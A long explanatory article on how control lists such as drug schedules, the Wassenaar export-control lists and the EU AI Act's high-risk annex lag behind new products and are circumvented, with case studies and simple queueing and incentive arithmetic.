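# Lag and circumvention in control lists, from export controls and drug scheduling to AI uses

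## What control lists are and how they can fail

In January 2009 Germany banned JWH-018, a synthetic drug with cannabis-like effects that shops had been selling in herbal smoking mixtures under the name "Spice". Four weeks later, mixtures containing a close relative, JWH-073, were on sale, according to *Spice flow the new street drug pharmacology* (2009), a Mind Hacks blog post about research on the ban. The ban did not cover JWH-073, which has similar effects and a side chain one carbon atom shorter.

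A control list is a legal list whose entries determine which things or activities carry special duties or bans. Germany's drug schedules are one example. Each entry consists of an item and the wording that defines what it covers. Governments use control lists for weapons technology, drugs and medical tests, and more recently for some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). After any control list is written, things eventually appear that did not exist, or that nobody was selling, at the time. Governments have decades of experience with this problem on the older lists, but almost none with the European Union's list of high-risk AI uses, because its duties start only in December 2027.

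Lag is the time between a new thing's appearance and the date the list covers it. It occurs even when everyone acts in good faith, because somebody has to notice the new thing, assess it and pass a legal act. In drug control, for example, governments and laboratories had reported more than 800 new psychoactive substances to the UN by December 2017. These are drugs of misuse that the UN drug conventions did not control when they appeared. By March 2017 the UN had put 27 under international control (Čepas and Risimović, 2019, *Mechanisms and Methods for Placing New Psychoactive Substances under Control*). This comparison somewhat overstates the failure, because most of these substances turn up in a few countries for a short time, and many probably never needed an international listing.

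Circumvention means deliberately changing a product, its description or its route so that the product falls outside an entry while serving the same purpose. JWH-073 was a changed product. According to the German study, it appeared too soon after the ban for suppliers to have started work only then, so they must have chosen and made it beforehand. Changing the description is easier. *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles* recounts that American sellers of similar mixtures labelled them "herbal incense" and "not for human consumption" to avoid prosecution. Changing the route might mean shipping a controlled machine through a third country.

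A wider entry leaves less room for both problems, but it can also cover harmless or useful things, which is called over-inclusion. The EU had this problem with its AI law before most of the law's duties had begun. In July 2026 it narrowed the definition of "safety component" because the old one was too unclear for companies to apply and risked extending high-risk status further than the danger justified, according to recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Software that only optimises performance or adds convenience now falls outside the term, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

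Displacement is a shift of supply or demand from a newly controlled thing to another thing, controlled or not. It overlaps with circumvention but is broader. A Spice smoker who switched to JWH-073 after the ban and one who went back to ordinary cannabis were both displaced, but only the first bought a product that a supplier had chosen to get around the listing. Displacement matters most when measuring whether a listing worked, because sales of the banned product can drop to nothing while the harm continues through a substitute.

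### Three older regimes

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers exports of conventional arms and of dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses. In December 1995 it succeeded COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies had kept sensitive technology from communist states. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by an American security non-profit, it has 42 participating states, whose representatives normally meet once a year and decide by consensus; an Experts Group prepares changes to the lists. The arrangement is not a treaty, and no body enforces it. Each state puts the agreed entries into its own law and runs its own licensing. States sometimes add their own controls, as several did on quantum computing when the group could not agree. Exporting a listed item from the EU requires an authorisation. According to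 The Brussels Times's *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the EU's September 2026 update adopted decisions that Wassenaar and two other export-control groups had made in 2025, and its additions included equipment for inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking.

Drugs are scheduled at two levels, international and national. Two UN conventions, of 1961 and 1971, list narcotic and psychotropic substances, and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can add to these lists without asking states to ratify each change. National laws have their own lists, which draw on the UN schedules but often go beyond them. Depending on the country, a government, a health ministry or an agency may have the power to add entries. As a result, a substance can be illegal in one EU country and uncontrolled in another. The consequences of listing are severe. When the US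 Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) puts a substance in Schedule I, the strictest American category, anyone who makes, sells, imports, researches or possesses it is subject to special controls, with criminal penalties for breaking them.

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III using rules about, for instance, how long a device stays in the body and whether it depends on a power source. The manufacturer applies these rules to its own product, based on the intended purpose it has stated. The class determines how much outside checking the product needs. For most class I devices the manufacturer's own declaration is enough, while higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. Laboratory tests are the only case here of a regime giving up its list. Until May 2022, EU law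 named high-risk tests one by one, including those for HIV and hepatitis, and let manufacturers declare most others compliant themselves. The law that replaced it assigns every test to a class by general criteria, a method known as rule-based classification.

### Five ways to write an entry

How easily someone can step around an entry depends a good deal on its wording.

The narrowest kind is the named listing, which covers one specified substance, product or use. In August 2026 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) listed three relatives of 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), an opioid-like compound found in the kratom plant. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) gives each one's full chemical name and adds its salts, isomers, esters and ethers, so that sellers can't avoid the listing through a trivial change of form. The order also covers each structure regardless of the numbering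 used in its chemical name. A named listing doesn't extend beyond such small variations. Two of the three substances, MGM-15 and MGM-16, differ by a single fluorine atom, and each needed its own entry. This was a temporary scheduling, a fast, time-limited listing made before the full assessment is complete, and it runs to August 2028.

Florida regulated the same family of drugs with a measured threshold. WUSF's *Florida extends crackdown with new rules on 7-OH, other kratom-related products* (2026) reports that the state's emergency rule of June 2026 bars any product with more than 1 milligram of 7-OH or six related compounds per gram or millilitre. The rule also requires at least 100 times as much mitragynine, kratom's main active ingredient, by mass. Kratom naturally contains 0.01 to 0.04 per cent 7-OH, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office, and the limit is equivalent to 0.1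 per cent, so plain leaf passes and strengthened tablets do not. Much of the Wassenaar dual-use list also sets numerical thresholds, such as for the precision of a machine tool or the speed of a chip. Because a threshold is measurable, a laboratory can check whether a product meets it, but a manufacturer can also design a product to fall just below it.

An entry can also describe a chemical structure. A generic definition specifies a molecular skeleton and which attachments, at which positions, bring a compound under control. Every compound that fits is illegal, including those nobody has made yet. Germany and other countries adopted such definitions after JWH-073 proved to be only the first of many replacements. *"Spice"-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reports that at least eight more substances of similar structure reached the German market within three years of the first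 finds. Britain had already used the method in April 2010 against the cathinones, a family of stimulants that includes mephedrone and that sellers passed off as "bath salts" or "plant food", according to the UK government's *Synthetic cathinones*. Even this broad definition missed naphyrone, a close structural relative, and websites that had sold mephedrone switched to products they called naphyrone, according to the *Home office naphyrone report* by the ACMD, the government's drug advisers. Ministers then introduced a second generic definition to stop manufacturers "tweaking the chemical structure", according to the UK government's *'Legal High' Naphyrone to be Class B Drug*.

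A few countries go further and define controlled drugs by their effect. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 covers any substance that can alter a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Changing a drug's molecule doesn't take it outside the act if it still has this effect. But the definition also fits coffee and beer, so the act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. A law that bans everything with a given effect, apart from listed exemptions, is called a blanket ban. It still relies on a list, but the list names what is allowed, so a new, harmless product with that effect is banned until it is added.

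The last method defines entries by intended purpose. Annex III of the EU's AI Act, the list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", whatever technique they use, so a new kind of model offered for credit scoring needs no new entry. The weakness is that the company selling the system states its purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines are meant to limit this by making providers describe a "clear and unambiguous" purpose, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. EU legislators did not rely on stated purpose alone when they banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which was added by the July 2026 amendments and applies from 2 December 2026, covers systems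 built for that use. It also covers systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Catch-all clauses

Legislators often supplement the list with a catch-all clause, which covers unlisted things based on their similarity to listed ones, their effect, their end use or their end user. The broadest form is a blanket ban. An analogue clause, such as the American one, treats an unlisted drug as listed if it is substantially similar to a listed one. EU export law has a catch-all based on end use, under which an unlisted item still needs a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be used in, for example, a chemical weapons programme.

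A catch-all clause lets the law apply to a new product from its first day on sale. But somebody still has to decide whether a molecule is similar enough to a listed one, or whether a buyer is suspect, and that decision comes after the product exists, sometimes in court after the sale. Sellers can also try to stay outside a clause's scope. American sellers of Spice labelled packets "not for human consumption" to try to avoid the analogue clause, which applies only to substances meant for people to consume.

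### Lists of AI uses

An AI use list is a legal list of AI applications that carry special duties. The best-known example, Annex III of the EU AI Act, has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It covers only 25 specific uses within these areas, such as filtering job applications, detecting cheating in exams, pricing life insurance, dispatching ambulances and helping officials examine asylum claims. AI that is not on the list can still be high-risk if it is a product covered by existing EU safety law, or a safety component of one.

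The provider of a listed system has to train it on data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, run a quality management system, put the system through a conformity assessment, monitor it once it is on the market and report serious incidents. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also reports that systems already on sale by then stay exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, though those meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

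Several Annex III entries include exceptions to avoid over-inclusion. The list covers credit scoring but not AI for detecting financial fraud, and systems for influencing how people vote but not tools that only organise a campaign's logistics. These exceptions spare harmless uses, but providers may also try to make their systems fit them. The Commission seems to expect some of this. Gowling WLG explains in *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* that, under the draft guidelines, splitting a system into modules will not take it out of the high-risk class. However, the European Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority.

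### Why legislators use lists anyway

Lists are common despite these problems mainly because they let people know in advance what is controlled. Under a pure drug list, as Čepas and Risimović point out, the state can act against someone only if the substance was formally under control before the police found it on them. This rule leaves a gap for new drugs, but it is also a basic protection in criminal law, and few lawyers would give it up lightly when the penalty is prison.

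Lists also make compliance easier. For an exporter with several thousand products, checking them against a list is mostly clerical work, whereas a rule such as "do not export anything that could help a hostile army" would require a judgement on every shipment. Governments benefit too, because they can copy one another's entries word for word, as the EU does with Wassenaar's.

Lists also restrain officials. A customs officer cannot hold up an unlisted machine just because they dislike the buyer, and a regulator cannot impose heavy obligations on a rival technology without a formal act that others can see and challenge. This shifts discretion to whoever writes the entries, rather than eliminating it.

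In practice, lists are less clear than this suggests. Wassenaar's members have repeatedly worked to make their entries "user-friendly" for exporters and licensing officers, and the EU needs guidelines to explain which AI systems its list covers. Still, the advantages are real, and they all depend on settling the wording before a case comes up. Settling it in advance also causes problems. A chemist who could read in the German schedules that a five-carbon side chain was illegal could also see that a four-carbon one was not. Vaguer wording would have left the chemist less certain of what was legal, but also everyone else who has to obey the list.

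## Theory of delay and avoidance in list-based law

No drafter could have listed every compound that followed JWH-073, and Pistor and Xu (2003) give a general reason in *Incomplete Law*. They call a law complete if its text settles every future case without ambiguity. They argue that no general law can do this, because it has to apply to many people for many years and lawmakers cannot foresee everything those people will do. The idea comes from economists' work on contracts, which also cannot cover every future event, so it matters who decides the points they leave open. The equivalent for laws is what Pistor and Xu call "residual lawmaking power", the power to interpret a law, adapt it and extend it to new cases.

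A law can be incomplete in two ways. Some laws describe a bad outcome broadly, as when a civil code makes people pay for damage they negligently cause, and leave open which actions count. Others specify the actions and inevitably miss some. Control lists and most criminal statutes belong to the second group. Pistor and Xu suspect that legislators accept the gaps in criminal law because of the principle of no punishment without law.

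The theft of electricity illustrates such a gap. In the late nineteenth century, some German households connected themselves to the power lines without paying. The law defined theft as taking another person's "thing", and the supreme court acquitted because it did not think electricity was one. To convict, it would have had to create a crime by analogy. The legislature made taking electricity a separate offence in April 1900. New York eventually adopted a broader offence, "theft of services", which covers both unpaid electricity and unpaid train rides.

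Legislatures, courts and regulators can all fill such gaps, but they act at different times. Legislatures make rules before harm occurs but typically take years to revise a statute. Courts can extend a law only when someone brings a case, usually after the harm. A regulator with delegated powers can watch a market, change the rules as it goes and step in without waiting for a complaint. Pistor and Xu favour regulators where change is fast, the harm would spread to many people and the dangerous actions can be described in standard terms. Designer drugs seem to meet these conditions, which is an argument for letting an agency add entries. An analogue clause instead leaves the courts to fill the gap.

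In a conference paper, Pistor and Xu (2004) note that early intervention is expensive and that regulators may stop the wrong activities. The 2003 article leaves out lobbying and corruption by assuming that legislatures, courts and regulators all pursue the public good. It therefore explains why somebody needs the power to extend a list, but not how quickly they will use it.

### Creative compliance

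People who want to escape a law look for its gaps and sometimes build products to fit them. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied tax and accounting, call this creative compliance, which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet 2001) describes precise rules as "recipes for avoidance".

British employers owed national insurance, a payroll contribution, on salaries but not on shares, so financial firms paid staff partly in shares. The government then extended the charge to payments in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms could see from this wording which property to change, so they switched to fine wine, which no recognised exchange traded but which employees could still turn into cash at once.

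A second scheme avoided a two-part definition. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of its board. To keep B's debts out of its accounts, A would take half the shares and let its bank take the other half. Each appointed half the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A controlled every decision without meeting either condition.

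Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that precise rules take more effort to write than vague standards but less to apply. People also tend to follow precise rules more closely, because it is easy to find out what they require. People planning to circumvent the rules can find this out just as easily.

Wider wording did not end the practice in Britain. In 1989 Parliament adopted a broad test of whether the parent "actually exercised control", and deliberately left the phrase undefined. Companies then set up 50-50 joint ventures and argued that neither partner exercised control. Broad principles also tend to turn back into rules. After judges remarked in the *Ramsay* tax case that a scheme's transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch", advisers wrote a business purpose into later schemes and made them last longer. An accounting standard that required companies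 to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts, because critics found it too vague. Companies asked for guidance, and some then treated the worked examples as new rules to get around.

McBarnet's evidence comes from interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, and from illustrative schemes. It shows how avoidance works, but not what share of entries fail this way. McBarnet also attributes much of the problem to attitudes, because creative compliance needs people with money or expertise who see the law as material to work on. If that is right, an entry that works in one industry could fail in another.

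### The arithmetic of lag

Even without avoidance, a list will always be missing something, and a theorem about queues gives a rough idea of how much. Little and Graves (2008) explain in *Little's Law* that the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there, or L = λW. For example, a student who receives 50 emails a day and usually has 150 waiting takes three days, on average, to answer one.

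For a drug list, a substance enters the queue when it first goes on sale and leaves when the list covers it. If 50 new substances appear each year and listing each one takes 18 months, about 50 × 1.5 = 75 unlisted substances are on sale at any time. These numbers are illustrative, and real arrival rates and delays vary a good deal.

A government can reduce the 75 unlisted substances by working faster or by widening its entries. If a generic definition catches 80 per cent of new substances from the day they appear, only 10 a year need their own listing, which leaves about 10 × 1.5 = 15 unlisted. To get the same result through speed alone, the government would have to list every substance in under four months.

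This calculation assumes steady arrivals. If arrivals jump from 50 to 100 a year and listing still takes 18 months, the number of unlisted substances climbs to 150 over the next year and a half. If the agency's capacity is fixed at 40 listings a year while 50 substances arrive, the backlog grows by 10 each year, each newcomer waits longer than the last, and there is no stable average. Little and Graves show that the formula can hold exactly without steady arrivals, provided the system is empty at the start and end of the period, as a supermarket is each day, but a drug market never empties like that.

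It also assumes that every substance is worth listing, but many disappear on their own. If half of the 50 leave the market after six months, the number on sale and unlisted falls from 75 to 50 without any government action. A simple count also gives the same weight to a compound that a few people tried as to one with thousands of regular users.

The biggest problem is that new arrivals may be a response to the list. Cohen and Kane observe in *Loopholes And Financial Innovation* that anyone who writes a rule creates loopholes at the same time. Suppose that 75 suppliers each keep one unlisted substance on sale, and each launches a replacement on the day the government lists the old one. There will then always be 75 unlisted substances, however fast the government works. Shortening the listing procedure from 18 months to nine raises the number of launches from 50 a year to 100. The formula still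 holds, since 50 × 1.5 and 100 × 0.75 both equal 75, but the faster turnover exposes users to more untested drugs. The generic definition also leaves 75 unlisted substances on sale if every supplier can find one in the 20 per cent it misses.

Real markets probably lie between these two models. The German suppliers who had JWH-073 on sale four weeks after the ban were close to the second. The economist Edward Kane described similar behavior by banks as part of a "regulatory dialectic" of rules and responses. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* (1981), he argued that when conditions change faster, regulated firms respond sooner and regulators respond later. Faster listing can still help in the second model, because suppliers must pay for a redesign twice as often and some may decide it is no longer worth it.

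### When redesign pays

A supplier facing a new entry can comply, break the law or redesign the product. Redesign pays when it costs less than compliance and less than the expected penalty (the chance of punishment multiplied by its size). The cost of redesign includes any sales the supplier loses because the new version is worse.

Suppose a supplier expects to earn $200,000 from a drug that the government is about to ban. Complying means giving up the $200,000. Selling the drug illegally carries a 30 per cent chance of a $1 million penalty, so the expected penalty is $300,000. If an unlisted replacement costs $50,000 to develop and would earn as much as the original, the supplier will redesign. Doubling the penalty would not change this choice, because the replacement is legal. But if a wider list entry raised the cost of redesign to $250,000, the supplier would comply, because redesign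 would cost more than the replacement would earn.

A catch-all clause can have the same effect by making the replacement risky. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a court will treat the replacement as listed, the supplier has to add $200,000 in expected penalties to the $50,000. Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016) describes a workaround that failed, an elaborate antenna system that the television streaming company Aereo built to fit a copyright loophole. But a catch-all clause adds little risk if officials rarely use it. McBarnet found that Britain's accounting review panel had the power to override literal compliance with the rules but, by 2001, had never used it against creative compliance. Some companies may still have held back because they did not know when the panel would act.

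In *Regulatory Policy for a Changing Financial Services Industry*, a book chapter from the mid-1980s, Kane states that a rule keeping banks out of other businesses works only if getting around it costs more than the extra profit from entering them. Kane thought that technology was steadily lowering this cost, and that banks could often do what they wanted by making small changes to their organisation or product labels. An entry that works when legislators write it can therefore stop working years later, even if its wording stays the same.

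### Products just below the line

Numerical thresholds make redesign especially attractive because a tiny change in the product can remove a large burden. The American gas guzzler tax, for example, rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) gives the example of a car that owes $4,500 if rated at 14.5 miles per gallon but $5,400 if rated at 14.4. A maker can gain that tenth of a mile per gallon with lighter parts, low-friction lubricants or panels that smooth the airflow under the car. On 2,000 cars, this would save $1.8 million in tax.

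Among taxed models from 1991 to 2009, Sallee and Slemrod found 150 with ratings just on the low-tax side of a step and 99 just on the high-tax side. If the two sides were equally likely, a gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand times. Neither cars too efficient to owe the tax nor light trucks, which are exempt, showed this clustering, so a quirk of engineering or testing is unlikely to explain it. A model with ten times the sales of another was about ten percentage points more likely to be on the low-tax side, as the avoidance condition predicts when a redesign has a fixed cost that the maker can spread over more cars.

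On a control list the favourable side is usually just below the threshold, and the jump is often larger, because crossing the line can mean a licence requirement or a ban. Chip designers facing export limits have the same incentive as the carmakers. Regulators can look for products clustered just below a threshold without having to prove what any one manufacturer intended. Such clustering isn't always bad, since a product that stays under a limit on something dangerous may be safer. For the car tax, however, Sallee and Slemrod calculated that the small adjustments around the steps did more harm than good.

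Some manufacturers change the product's category instead of its rating. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. In Indonesia, which taxed motorcycles less than cars, three-wheeled motorcycles appeared that seated up to eight passengers. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser so that American regulators would count it as a light truck, according to Written Description. The engineers could have spent that effort on something more useful, although the legal scholar Dan Burk argues that some inventions of this kind have unexpected benefits.

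### Four expectations to test

If these arguments are right, more decision steps should mean a longer lag. Each extra body adds working time and a wait for its next meeting. If a committee meets once a year and new items arrive evenly through the year, an item waits six months on average for discussion. Disagreement may matter more than the number of steps, though, as the nine years spent on one accounting standard suggest. A fair test would compare the lag for similar items under procedures with different numbers of steps.

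Suppliers will probably switch to the nearest unlisted substitute, because a small redesign usually costs less than a big one and keeps more customers. Employers switched from paying bonuses in shares to paying them in wine for this reason. "Nearest" needs to be defined in advance, for example by similarity of structure or effect, or any replacement will seem to confirm the prediction. If most buyers stopped buying or went back to an older product after a ban, that would count against the prediction.

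Wider entries should reduce variants but increase over-inclusion. The joint ventures that followed the 1989 company law suggest that some variants will remain. Over-inclusion is harder to measure, because nobody records the research that chemists decide not to start. Requests for exemptions and licences for harmless uses give only a partial count.

Control at a bottleneck in supply should work better than control at the point of sale. A bottleneck is an ingredient, machine or service that many versions of a product need and few suppliers provide. Relabelling a packet or altering a molecule doesn't help a seller avoid the control if the new version needs the same controlled ingredient. There are also fewer firms to inspect. The advantage holds only if the ingredient is harder to replace than the finished product and the government can enforce the law against its suppliers. If chemists can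 easily switch to another starting material, the authorities will have to keep adding starting materials to the list, as they would with finished products.

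## Records of how long it takes to list something new

The end of a lag is easy to date, because governments publish the day on which an entry takes effect, but the choice of starting date is often open. A university laboratory in South Carolina first made JWH-018 in the 1990s for research on how cannabis acts on the brain. Shops sold Spice for several years before December 2008, when chemists in Germany and Austria identified JWH-018 in it. Germany banned the compound the next month. The lag was a few weeks counted from identification, several years from the first sales of Spice, and more than a decade from the first synthesis. Official files rarely record when a thing first existed, only when somebody noticed it or proposed to control it, so most of the delays below are minimums.

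### The Wassenaar year

A new entry on the Wassenaar dual-use list starts as a proposal from one participating state. Technical specialists from the member governments debate the year's proposals, including their definitions and thresholds, at several Experts Group meetings before winter. The proposals they agree on go to the plenary, usually in December. If even one state still objects then, the proposal has to wait for the next year's round. After the plenary, the arrangement publishes the new lists on its website and each state puts the changes into its own law, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a think tank commentary that attributes the delay to the unanimity requirement and the single annual plenary.

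The national stage takes most of another year. The EU's 2025 update drew on a Wassenaar list dated 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The European Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025. It then had to give the European Parliament and the member states' governments two months to object, and it published the text on 14 November, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The new entries took effect the next day, a little over 11 months after the date on the Wassenaar list.

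Other governments are no quicker. The United States put the December 2022 decisions into its own list on 18 October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Britain expected its version of the 2025 decisions to take effect in early December 2026, a year after the plenary, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). At this pace, a proposal submitted in spring and accepted by everyone that December becomes law about 20 months after submission.

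Part of the EU's delay arises because the Commission collects the decisions of several export-control groups and replaces the whole annex once a year. This spares exporters a stream of small amendments, but early decisions have to wait for later ones. The 2025 update also included changes from the missile-technology control group's revised list of March 2024, so those changes took 20 months to become EU law. The delay also gives exporters months of notice after Wassenaar publishes its list, during which they can keep shipping a newly listed item without a licence unless a national control or a catch-all clause already applies.

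### Russia's veto and the ways around it

Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, has used its veto to block updates to the arrangement's control list since invading Ukraine in 2022, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The other members cannot expel Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and creating one would require Russia's consent.

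The list kept changing despite the veto. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the 2024 changes across the export-control groups as "restricted in number" because of Russia's behaviour. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members at the plenary of 3–4 December 2025 revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting and vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The chair's examples do not include quantum computers or advanced chipmaking equipment, which several Western members had been trying to control. If the recent pace holds, anything agreed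 at the next plenary, due in Vienna in December 2026, will reach EU and British law in late 2027.

States that wanted those controls sooner adopted them alone. CSIS lists national measures from 2024, beginning with French controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February. Britain followed in March, Canada in June and Italy in July, and by October Japan, the Netherlands and Norway had acted too. On 6 September the US Commerce Department linked many of these lists by controlling 24 technologies and offering a licence exception to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified at first, nine of them in Europe, though not all for every technology. Governments that copied the American entries got easier trade in the items, and because the framework needed no plenary or vote, those that declined could not stop the others.

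The speed also created a loophole inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. A company could send a machine from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, warned of this loophole in 2024. The Commission called the practice "forum shopping", according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which summarises a European Parliament briefing. These warnings do not show how many exporters used the loophole, but they suggest that when neighbours list the same item at different times, exporters can avoid the controls by shipping through whichever country lists it last.

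A common EU entry would close that route, but EU law lets the Commission amend the dual-use list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international groups or under treaties. The Commission raised the problem in a white paper in January 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that ministers agreed in May to work on bringing the controls Russia was blocking into EU law.

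The Commission eventually found a way to use the power it already had. On 23 May 2025 the member states informed it that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated these as commitments made within the arrangement, even though the arrangement had not added the items to its own list. Its September 2025 update therefore included quantum computers, chipmaking and chip-testing equipment, advanced computing circuits and machines for 3D printing. Reaching agreement took 16 months from the white paper, and the legal procedure then took less than six months. By the time it ended, the French controls were 21 months old.

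The Brussels Times reported that the September 2026 update again contained extra commitments by member states, so the workaround seems to be becoming the normal route, and it may weaken the original one. Wassenaar's controls do not single out any country, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that controls aimed at particular states or at strategic advantage could undermine the legitimacy of the international groups. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel apply similar controls without being members, and they might have less reason to do so if the list came to look like one bloc's trade policy.

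### The intrusion software entry

Members can also agree quickly on a flawed entry. In 2012 and 2013, researchers found that governments were using commercial spyware, including a British-German product called FinFisher, against journalists and political opponents. Britain proposed a control, and the plenary adopted it in December 2013.

The entry depended on a new term, "intrusion software". This meant software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to either extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that the program ran outside instructions. The drafters controlled the systems and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion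 software itself, so taking an infected laptop abroad did not count as exporting a controlled item. Notes to the definition excluded debuggers and a few other common tools.

Security researchers objected that the definition also described their own work. To prove that a flaw in a program is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to make the program run outside instructions. Most exploits fit the second half of the definition. Explaining to a software company abroad how an exploit works could then count as exporting the technology for developing intrusion software. Sending a sample attack to a colleague in another country during an incident, when even a day's delay matters, could count too. Companies that sell tools for testing their customers' defences had a similar problem, because those tools generate and deliver exploits by design.

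The EU brought the entry into force at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published a draft in May 2015, proposing to require licences for every destination except Canada and to be particularly strict about tools with undisclosed exploits. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, reportedly because its lawyers could not work out how to take the research across borders legally. The withdrawal is one of the few visible effects of the entry's over-inclusion, since nobody counted the flaws that researchers decided not to report.

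The department abandoned the draft within months, and in early 2016 the US government decided to seek changes to the entry itself. The members did not agree on the main changes at the December 2016 plenary, but they did a year later. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and replaced the references to operating and communicating with intrusion software with the narrower "command and control". The EU adopted the revised wording in December 2018, after applying the original for four years.

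The United States took even longer. The Commerce Department issued a rule in October 2021 that exempts most cybersecurity exports from licensing but keeps controls on many sales to foreign governments. The rule took effect in March 2022, and the department published the final version that May. Wassenaar added the entry in one round but took four years to correct it, and American law had no working version until more than eight years after the original vote.

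The correction was slow partly because corrections need the same consensus as additions, and members who have already put the old wording into law have less reason to hurry. The critics also had to show that a harm was likely before most of it had happened. The removal of the temperature sensors and underwater equipment suggests that corrections can be faster, but it did not require new wording that would spare researchers and still cover spyware vendors.

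### UN, American and British drug listings

A UN drug listing starts when a state or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN that a substance may need control. A WHO expert committee then reviews the evidence on its effects, its potential for dependence and its medical uses, and recommends a schedule. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on the recommendation, usually in March. A decision under the 1961 convention binds each state once that state receives notice, while one under the 1971 convention takes full effect 180 days after notice. States still have to change their own laws if those laws do not automatically follow the UN schedules.

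Many governments listed JWH-018, so it can be used to compare their procedures. Germany listed it about a month after chemists identified it. The German health ministry can add a substance by emergency order for up to a year, without the consent of the parliament's upper house. Britain controlled JWH-018 in December 2009 under a generic definition. The United States followed in March 2011, and the UN commission voted to list it in March 2015, more than six years after identification.

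The UN's formal steps took up very little of those six years. The WHO committee reviewed JWH-018 in June 2014, and the commission voted nine months later. The compound had waited five and a half years for that review, and the committee did not meet at all between 2006 and 2012. Most of the American delay also came before the formal process began. The DEA announced in November 2010 that it intended to list the compound and did so just over three months later, but almost two years had passed before the announcement.

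The American order was a temporary scheduling. For a permanent listing, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has to assess eight factors, including current scientific knowledge of the drug's pharmacology and how likely users are to become dependent. If HHS recommends against control, the DEA may not list the substance. For a temporary order, the DEA considers only three of the eight: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk to public health. It must give 30 days' notice. The order lasts two years and can be extended for a third if proceedings for a permanent listing are under way. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes both procedures.

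The notice period is only a month, so collecting evidence probably accounts for much of the two-year delay in listing JWH-018. All three factors concern what is happening, or may soon happen, to users, and the DEA has little evidence of this until the drug has turned up in seizures, hospitals and autopsies. A quicker procedure cannot remove this part of the lag, because the law requires signs of harm before the government can act.

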